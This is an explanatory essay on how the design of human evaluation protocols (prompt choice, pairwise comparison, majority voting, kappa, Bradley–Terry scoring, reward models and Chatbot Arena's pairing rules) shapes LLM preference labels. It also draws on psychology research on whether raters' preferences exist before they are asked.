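# How human evaluation protocols shape the label recorded as "human preference"

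## What happens between a person reading two answers and a record that says "preferred"?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types. Many prompts have no single correct answer. Two letters of apology, or two explanations of quantum physics for a beginner, can differ a good deal in quality without either being wrong, so developers ask people to judge. Most often, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a computer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. This record is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train and rank models and to check automatic graders, and they commonly call the whole collection "human preferences".

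The rater is the person who judges the answers, and may be a crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user. The protocol is the full set of choices that turns the rater's judgment into the stored label: the prompts, the answers, the screen, the question, the raters, and the rule for merging judgments when several people look at the same pair. Researchers have to make each of these choices, and could nearly always have made it differently. For this reason, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review by researchers at Tufts University and the US Army, treats human evaluation as a measuring instrument that researchers need to design and check before anyone relies on its results.

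### One label from start to finish

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer a small custom-built web page to the usual block of chat text. A user who asks how to learn the piano, for example, might get a practice tool with live feedback. The paper's human study is fairly typical, and it is documented in enough detail to follow a single label through it.

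The process begins with a prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, write 100 user queries, spread evenly over ten subject areas and split between short requests of under fifteen words and long ones full of context. In a smaller follow-up, they asked the raters for their own prompts instead.

One answer was a page from the new system, and the other was plain chat text from Claude 3.7 or OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 26% of cases, Claude 3.7 had also produced an unrequested "artifact", a separate document or small app alongside its text. The researchers deleted the artifacts and kept only the text. This made the comparison a cleaner test of pages against text, but a less faithful test of the new system against Claude as its users knew it. Keeping the artifacts would have been just as defensible.

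The rater then saw the query and two options, "Example A" and "Example B", and opened each as a web page. A timer checked that the rater had looked at them, for at least three seconds in the form that the paper reproduces. The new system could take several minutes to build a page, but a rater who opens finished pages presumably never experiences that wait. The obvious alternative is a live screen, as on Chatbot Arena, a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Visitors type a prompt, watch two anonymous models reply, and can keep chatting until they have a favourite.

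Below the two options, Chen and colleagues asked about seven qualities, including fit to the query, ease of learning and visual appeal. A rubric, or set of written criteria, explained in a line or two what counted as better or weaker on each. The form then asked which "website" was the overall winner. For every question, the rater could choose A, B or a tie. In this method, called pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better. The researchers could have used ratings instead, where the rater scores a single answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7.

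The question participants are asked can greatly affect how often they state a preference. In a larger and more recent project, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had people talk to two models at once and then compare them on five counts. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety after the same conversations.

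For the web-page study, researchers recruited 428 raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, at $16 an hour. All were employed native English speakers in the United States who used chatbots regularly and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90%. Only 2.3% were 65 or older. Petrova and colleagues also used Prolific but sought a broader sample, recruiting 23,404 participants from 22 overlapping demographic groups in the US and the UK.

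Three raters judged each pair, and a majority vote determined the label. Merging several judgments into one this way is called aggregation. If two raters choose the page and the third chooses the chat text, the stored label is a win for the page, the same as if all three had chosen it. Because there are three options, the raters can also split one each, so the rule must cover that case too. The alternative is to store all three choices and let whoever uses the data merge them. Chen and colleagues also discarded submissions from raters who failed trap questions, and from some who had low agreement with other raters and were found on review to have been careless.

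Counting the stored rows gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred a given system's answer. Against Claude 3.7's chat text, the web pages won 84% of the time, tied 4% and lost 12%. The "up to a 72% improvement in human preference" in the paper's abstract is 84 minus 12. Against GPT-4o's chat text, the figures were 69%, 1% and 30%. Majority voting tends to widen a lead. If each rater independently had a 75% chance of choosing the page on every pair, a majority vote of three raters would label the page as preferred in about 84% of pairs.

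In the follow-up, 76 people each supplied five queries of the kind they normally type and then judged the answers themselves. The pages won 50.8% of those 380 comparisons, tied 8.2% and lost 41.1%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their main finding. The direction of the result does support it, but the lead fell from 72 points to under 10. The change in queries may not explain the whole drop, because the follow-up also differed in using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for both kinds of answer, asking only for an overall verdict, and having one person decide each case.

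### Agreement, reliability and validity

Since three people judged each pair, it is possible to ask how often they gave the same judgment. That is agreement, and the raw percentage flatters everyone, because two people clicking at random between two buttons will match half the time. Statisticians correct for this with kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching judgments and p_e is the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each option. Take two raters and 100 pairs of answers:

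| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 50 | 10 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 20 | 20 |

The two raters match on 70 of 100 pairs, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. Rater 1 picks A 60% of the time and Rater 2 picks it 70% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. If both raters picked A 80% of the time and still matched on 70 pairs, chance agreement would rise to 0.68 and kappa would drop to about 0.06.

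This two-rater version is Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525, which they describe as moderate. If their raters had used the three options equally often, two raters would have agreed on about 68% of items. The more the votes concentrate on one option, the more raw agreement is needed to produce the same kappa.

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Evidence about it includes agreement between raters and test-retest consistency, which is how often the same rater gives the same judgment on seeing the same item again. Validity is how far a measurement captures what people say it measures, and a protocol can be reliable without being valid. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of raters who consistently prefer longer answers even where length has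 nothing to do with correctness. These raters would have excellent agreement, but their labels would be a poor record of which answer was correct.

The same worry may apply to the web-page study. Its widest margin was on visual appeal, where raters preferred the pages to Claude's text by 89% to 3%. Even if every rater agrees that a page about quantum physics looks better, that isn't evidence that anyone learns more physics from it. The label is reasonably direct evidence that people like the pages, but much weaker evidence that the pages help people more.

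Low agreement is harder to read than high agreement. The raters may have been careless, or the criterion vague, or the raters may want different things from an answer. Kappa comes out the same in all these cases. (It is also an open question whether each rater had a preference at all before the form asked for one.)

### From labels to scores

Win rates compare two systems at a time. To place many systems on one scale, researchers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor i a single score s_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

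P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

A competitor's chance of winning depends only on the gap between its score and its opponent's. Equal scores give each a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher scorer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes none of these chances, so analysts fix one competitor's score at zero. They then find the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable.

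In the web-page study, the pages beat Claude's text in 84 of every 96 comparisons that weren't ties. Those are odds of 7 to 1, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 7, about 1.95. In the follow-up with people's own queries, the gap is about 0.21. On the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, the gaps are roughly 338 and 37 points.

This convenience requires a strong assumption. If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, then A must beat C 88% of the time, and the model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also gives each competitor a single score for all raters. The fitted scores would be the same whether a 60–40 split came from a population in which each person is slightly unsure or from one in which 60% firmly want one answer and 40% firmly want the other. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *DARC* that most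 current training methods still treat preference labels as noisy readings of one underlying score, even though raters disagree for systematic reasons.

### What developers do with the labels

The use with the largest consequences is training. Developers fit a reward model, which is a model that learns from preference labels to predict which answer people would prefer, and then train another model to produce answers that earn high predicted scores. The fitting step is Bradley–Terry again, with answers in place of competitors. For each stored pair the reward model gives the winning answer a score r_w and the losing answer a score r_l, and the training procedure adjusts the model to shrink the penalty

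−log( 1 / (1 + exp(r_l − r_w)) )

The penalty is about 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The procedure takes the label as given, so a tired rater's mistaken click affects the scores as much as a considered choice.

Three projects from the early 2020s did much to establish how companies gather preference labels, and they made quite different choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that wrote better summaries of Reddit posts. Their raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Then, with the post in view, they marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The OpenAI team defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and it trained raters and kept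 those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On a subset of comparisons, the raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. The team used only one rater for most pairs, choosing to label more pairs rather than get better labels. It knew that more raters would help, because where it had enough shared comparisons, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

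In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to answers to prompts that customers had typed into an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one person's ranking could become 36 rows of data. These rows are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled them in with all the others, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. The definition of "better" also changed during the project. The researchers asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could in principle have given the same pair opposite labels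 at the two stages and followed the instructions both times. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the identity of the employer all influenced the preferences they collected.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave raters much more freedom. Crowd workers held live conversations on subjects of their choice and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. They largely used their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The form recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and stored the rest as wins of equal weight, regardless of strength. Crowd workers and researchers agreed about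 63% of the time, which the team called poor.

These agreement figures are not directly comparable. The 63% and 77% measure agreement between raters and researchers, while the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues found measures agreement among their training raters, and the tasks also differed. It still helps to correct for chance: if raters choose each of two options equally often, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46 and 63% is a kappa of 0.26.

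The most public use of preference labels is ranking models. By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and Chiang and colleagues used Bradley–Terry scores to turn them into a leaderboard. They asked users to compare answers rather than score them because so many different users were unlikely to share one grading standard. Their form had separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", two judgments that a single tie button would record as the same label.

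Preference labels are also used to test LLM judges, language models that grade answers in place of human raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertisements inside chatbot replies, scores judges on whether they predict the human label (version A, version B or a tie) that remained after quality filtering. Such tests can be very small. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten graduate-student volunteers compared 20 pairs of outputs, and on average 87% of them agreed with the judge. The researchers used only pairs that the judge had scored unequally, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on pairs the judge considered equal.

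Chen and colleagues ran a similar check with Claude 3.7 as the judge, and it matched the human labels 69.0% of the time. They consider this good enough for convenient large-scale use, but warn that the judge may favour longer outputs and hence their own system. The figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the raters agreed with each other, because disagreement among them limits how well any judge can match their labels. The check also treats the human labels as correct, so if raters had overlooked a factual error in an attractive page, a judge that caught it would be marked down.

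## Does the rater have a preference before being asked?

A preference label may report a preference the rater had before being asked, in which case the protocol can only measure it well or badly. Many psychologists instead favour the view that people work out a preference as they answer, using whatever the question and the screen bring to mind. A rater may also have no preference and answer only because the form requires it.

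*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) compares three views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best, at least for complex or unfamiliar options.

If a rater has a preference before being asked, giving two different answers to the same question means at least one was a mistake, and more careful measurement should help. If the rater forms the preference on the spot, two rating forms can produce opposite labels that are equally sincere, and there may be no true label for better measurement to find. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a single answer, so they have to ask the same person again, either later or in a different way.

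### Asking again later

The classic evidence comes from a political survey that Converse (1964) analysed in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. The same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Converse had no comparable survey of politicians, but estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

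If people were gradually changing their minds, an answer from two years ago should predict today's answer better than one from four years ago. Converse found that both predicted it about equally well. He proposed that the public consists of people with a fixed opinion on an issue and people who answer at random. On this model, 13 matches in 20 would mean that about 30% of people have an opinion and 70% answer at random, half of whom match by chance. The model almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that question. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well. Political scientists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

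However, the same figures could arise if everyone had only a weak opinion. Suppose each person leans permanently to one side and gives that side's answer about 77% of the time. About 65% of people would then give the same answer in any two interviews. Just under half would give the same answer three times in a row, which the mixture of fixed opinions and coin tosses also predicts.

Converse's best evidence for real differences between people came from respondents who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that topic were much steadier. The wording was evidently good enough for people who cared about the subject, so the questions alone did not cause the instability in other respondents' answers. Kinder (2006) therefore argues in *Belief systems today* that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that people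 hold with conviction as to non-attitudes.

### Asking in a different way

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

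In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and said how strongly they preferred their choice. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A person with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern called preference reversal.

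Neither indifference nor random error explains the reversals. On a four-point scale, students rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they went on to reverse it, and 3.06 when they didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a model in which a proportion p of true preferences favour the safe bet and students sometimes misreport them. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, which gives that maximum, reversals in the two directions should be equally common. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in only 3.1%.

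Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people process the same information differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downward, usually by too little, so they overprice bets with a large but unlikely payoff. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds.

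A later experiment used real money, careful instructions and three rounds of every question. Of its 14 students, six always reversed when they had chosen the safe bet and five sometimes did. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose the safer of two bets all three times. He also priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could exploit this by selling him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapping it for the safer one he says he prefers, and buying that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer without having played either bet. His answers were consistent within each format, so repeating only one format would not have exposed the contradiction.

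Economists were sceptical, since standard theories of choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of preference. Slovic recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments in 1979 to discredit the finding. They addressed 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A rater who sees each pair of answers once, and never learns whether a judgment was good, presumably gets none of that help.

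Slovic calls preferences of this kind constructed. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude in having reasons behind it. The safe bet is nearly certain to pay, and the long shot could pay a lot, and the question affects which of these reasons counts for more. (Whether choices and ratings also diverge for model answers is a separate empirical matter.)

### Similar prompts, different scores

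Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI training data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model with a reward model built on preference labels. The paper argues that developers have worked hard on combining and modelling people's judgments without first checking that the judgments are preferences.

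Most datasets can't be used for such a check because the same rater rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that can. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, rather than their preference between answers.

The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same rater had scored. The similarity cut-off was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

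| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Pooled rate | Median rater's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates can differ because the pooled rate gives more weight to raters with more pairs, while the median counts every rater equally. If one rater is inconsistent on 10 of 100 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on three of five, the pooled rate is 16 in 110, or about 15%, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

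Another explanation may matter more here. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a far larger PRISM pool at the same cut-off, with 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% is close enough to this figure that it probably comes from the larger pool. A pool of that size may well include different answers to the same prompt, and someone who scores a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 has not contradicted themselves. The median is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar prompts.

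The 136 pairs have a milder form of the same problem. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but only 65 also had identical answers. Requiring the same model as well left 44 cases, in which one person had scored exactly the same exchange differently on separate occasions. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
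|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

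It is hard to think of a preference that would put the same greeting, "Hello", at both ends of the scale. But a reader could reasonably see the neutral reply about West as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

These 44 cases show that such swings happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how many of all repeated exchanges drew non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on judgment. The researchers considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. That criterion makes it unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content were classed as non-attitudes, although the researchers treat this pattern as support for their categories. A slip of the hand or a changed idea of what the scale was for could have produced some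 of the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

The 673 observations behind the PluriHarms figure come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. The headline figure still counts raters as inconsistent if they agreed and scored that prompt more than 15 points higher. Going by the appendix's definitions, these cases make up about 106 of the 240 observations counted as inconsistent.

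The other three pairs provide a cleaner test, because the researchers judged that the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 observations, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and further apart in 16.7%. Consistency varied considerably by topic, with 89% of raters staying within 15 points on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 58% on two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One rater scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater without technical knowledge could sincerely find the reactor prompt about overriding controls and ignoring alarms more worrying than the one about maximising power output.

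The 15-point threshold is also fairly low. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were from 0 to 100 and later rescored some of them. Scores shifted, mostly by up to 25 points, even on control texts, where two raters had originally been within three points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a higher threshold, two standard deviations of the rater's own score shifts. In their widest pools of prompt pairs, this cut the inconsistent share from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms. Some inconsistency remains, but how much depends heavily on the threshold.

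### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential finding is that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from a random set of the same rater's scores

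A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points lower. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

The inconsistency score may partly measure how finely raters distinguish between prompts, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates a mild privacy question from a dangerous one will have high variance within the theme, and so a high score. If the score does capture unreliability, the result is serious, because unreliable raters would then bias labels towards "harmless" instead of erring evenly in both directions.

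Changing the panel also flips some labels, whoever is removed. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Prompts near the threshold would presumably flip with random halves too, so a comparison with random halves would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency. The 18.6% is better evidence that harm labels depend on who is on a small panel than that removing the less consistent raters makes the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

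Inconsistency probably isn't limited to a few bad workers. It varied smoothly across raters, with no separate cluster of careless ones, and age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted it. A developer therefore couldn't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

### The same pair, three days later

Similar prompts are an indirect test, and scores on a 100-point scale can easily shift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this directly with pairwise comparisons. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

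| First judgment | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

One might have expected steadier choices, since these raters were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had screened the pairs for substantial differences. But the 32% of comparisons in which raters didn't repeat their choice are not all reversals, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as not choosing the same side. Raters repeated clear preferences more often than slight ones, as one would expect, but with ten raters and 75 comparisons, the 15-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless acted on it by building and testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 pairs from 821 usable judgments.

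The overall rate is ambiguous in the same way as Converse's surveys. Setting ties aside, 68% agreement would result if raters had a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. It would also result if they had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer on every pair. Distinguishing these possibilities would require many more repeats of each item, which soon becomes impractical because raters remember what they have read.

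Raters may not remember their own choices well enough to notice when they are switched. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 raters choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Raters reported the swap only 9% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. One rater picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

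This experiment is weaker evidence about the original preference than it first appears. The page showed one answer with no A or B beside it, so raters could object only if they remembered which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. They could have chosen well and then forgotten. Some explanations still fitted the original choice, which suggests that those raters remembered something of it. But the result does suggest that written reasons are poor evidence that a label records a considered preference.

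### When does the instability matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and that raters probably have stable preferences about those. A rater looking at two finished answers also has more information than a voter asked about foreign aid. This defence of preference labels is strongest when the difference is clear and raters agree on what they are judging. It is weaker for close pairs and for contested matters, such as whether a reply is neutral or evasive. A rater's certainty isn't enough to show that a preference is stable, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt just as strongly about the choices they later reversed.

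Another defence is that wavering is informative. If a rater would choose A 75% of the time, that is a weak preference for A, and a Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be sensible. It makes sense when the rater is weighing real but conflicting considerations, such as brevity and detail, but much less sense when the choice follows the wording of the question or the order of the answers, because the model then learns to exploit those features. The defence also depends on having enough judgments to see the 75–25 split. One judgment per pair records only a win for A or B, so a developer has to infer the weakness of the preference from similar pairs.

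The most common reply, that errors average out over many raters, holds for random noise but not for errors with a common cause, as Wu also argues. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and only 40 have a real preference, with 30 favouring A and 10 favouring B. If the other 60 choose at random and split evenly, A still wins 60 to 40, though its share is lower than the 75% it has among raters with a real preference. If 45 of those 60 instead pick B because it is longer, B wins 55 to 45. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would make this result more precise but would not correct it.

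Averages of human judgments can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves, and the overall preferences in the two halves matched with a reliability above 0.96. This is good evidence that chance errors had largely cancelled out in the totals. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, which would appear in both halves, and it doesn't mean the label on any single pair is equally reliable.

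PluriHarms contains an example of each outcome. Two differently worded questions about finding security flaws in software received average harm scores of 48.2 and 49.3. Although 22% of raters scored the two questions more than 30 points apart, the individual differences cancelled out in the averages. On the two reactor prompts, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but more of them shifted in the same direction, so the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A larger panel would probably have found a similar gap.

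## How does the choice of prompts, answers and pairs affect which model wins?

Before anyone votes, someone chooses the prompts, the models, the model versions and which answers to pair. Each of these choices can change which model wins, even when raters have firm, stable preferences, because raters can judge only what they are shown.

### The mix of prompts

Suppose raters prefer model A to model B on 70% of coding prompts but on only 40% of chat prompts. A's overall win rate then depends on how many of the prompts are about coding:

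| Share of coding prompts | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% | 46% |

A comes out ahead whenever more than a third of the prompts are about coding. It leads by 56 Elo points with the first mix and trails by 28 with the second, even though no rater has changed their mind. This 84-point swing is large by the standards of current leaderboards. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

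An overall win rate is a good guide only for people whose prompts resemble the mix used to compute it. The 70% figure suits a programmer choosing a coding assistant, and the 40% figure suits someone who mostly wants to chat, so neither mix is correct in general.

Some researchers fix the mix of prompts in advance, as Chen and colleagues did by spreading their queries evenly over ten subjects. Arena lets its users determine the mix. Chiang and colleagues put no ready-made prompts on the site because they wanted varied questions from real use. The drawback is that the mix changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian could therefore have risen in the ranking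 without improving.

Users also send the same prompts repeatedly. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 single-turn conversations that the AI company Cohere received through Arena, and removing duplicates shrank the monthly sets by 20% on average. Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of votes that count for its most frequent prompts, which excludes around 10% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site's operators can also influence the mix of prompts by suggesting tasks. By November 2026, Arena's home page was suggesting tasks such as building a landing page or a browser game, which presumably brings in more prompts of that kind.

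One remedy is to rank models separately for different kinds of prompt, as Arena does for several languages and occupations. Its Expert ranking, introduced in November 2025, uses only the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific and demanding questions and separates the models more sharply. That makes it a better guide for specialists, but it leaves out nearly everything users ask.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

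Pairing affects how reliable the labels look. Suppose every rater independently has the same chance of preferring the stronger model's answer:

| Chance of preferring the stronger model | How often two raters agree | Votes needed to measure the gap equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 1 × |
| 75% | 63% | 1.3 × |
| 90% | 82% | 2.8 × |

When two models are almost evenly matched, two raters agree about half the time, as they would by chance, even if both read every word. When one model is much stronger, they agree 82% of the time without being any more careful. A researcher can therefore raise agreement by choosing easier pairs.

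For ranking models, close pairs are more useful. If a strong model meets a weak one, another win for the strong model adds little information. In a Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of the score gap after n votes is

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. The error is smallest when p is 50%, which is also where individual labels are least repeatable. A protocol that ranks models efficiently will therefore tend to produce labels on which raters disagree.

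Chiang and colleagues accordingly showed users similar models together more often than random pairing would. They also developed a rule that sets a pair's chance of selection in proportion to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v measures how much its results vary. The difference is how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty. A pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400 if v is the same for both.

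Choosing pairs this way can change a model's raw win rate even when its quality stays the same. A model with a score of 1500 should win 50% of its matches against equals and 76% against models at 1300. If it plays half its matches against each group, it should win 63% overall. If the site raises the share of matches against equals to 90%, its win rate falls to 53%.

### What the scores correct for

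Bradley–Terry scores correct for the strength of opponents, because a win over a strong model raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Chiang and colleagues added a second correction for uneven pairing. They divided each vote's weight by the chance of drawing that pair, so if one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. Without these weights, the scores would mainly fit the most common pairs, because a single score per model never fits the votes perfectly. The weighting also widens the margin of error.

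Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the rules in force in October 2026, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena uses. That is a reasonable claim about pairing, but reweighting the pairs doesn't change which prompts people typed. In the coding example, the fitted scores would still put A ahead with one mix of prompts and behind with the other.

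Retiring old models can make this worse, because a retired model's record comes only from prompts submitted while it was active. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the first common early on and the second common later. One model had a 90% chance of beating another on the first task and a 20% chance on the second. When one of the four models left halfway through, the final ranking changed completely. Singh and colleagues invented the win chances, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure it on the real site. In extreme cases, where the models fall into two groups that never meet or one group wins every match against the other, there are no usable scores because no finite set of scores fits the data best.

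### Choosing which version gets a public score

A company usually has several candidate versions of a model, so it matters who decides which one appears on the leaderboard, and when. In April 2025, Arena announced that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 on the site for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025). Arena added the downloadable version separately.

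*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's word for pairwise comparisons) covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study when one of those models seemed to appear too rarely.

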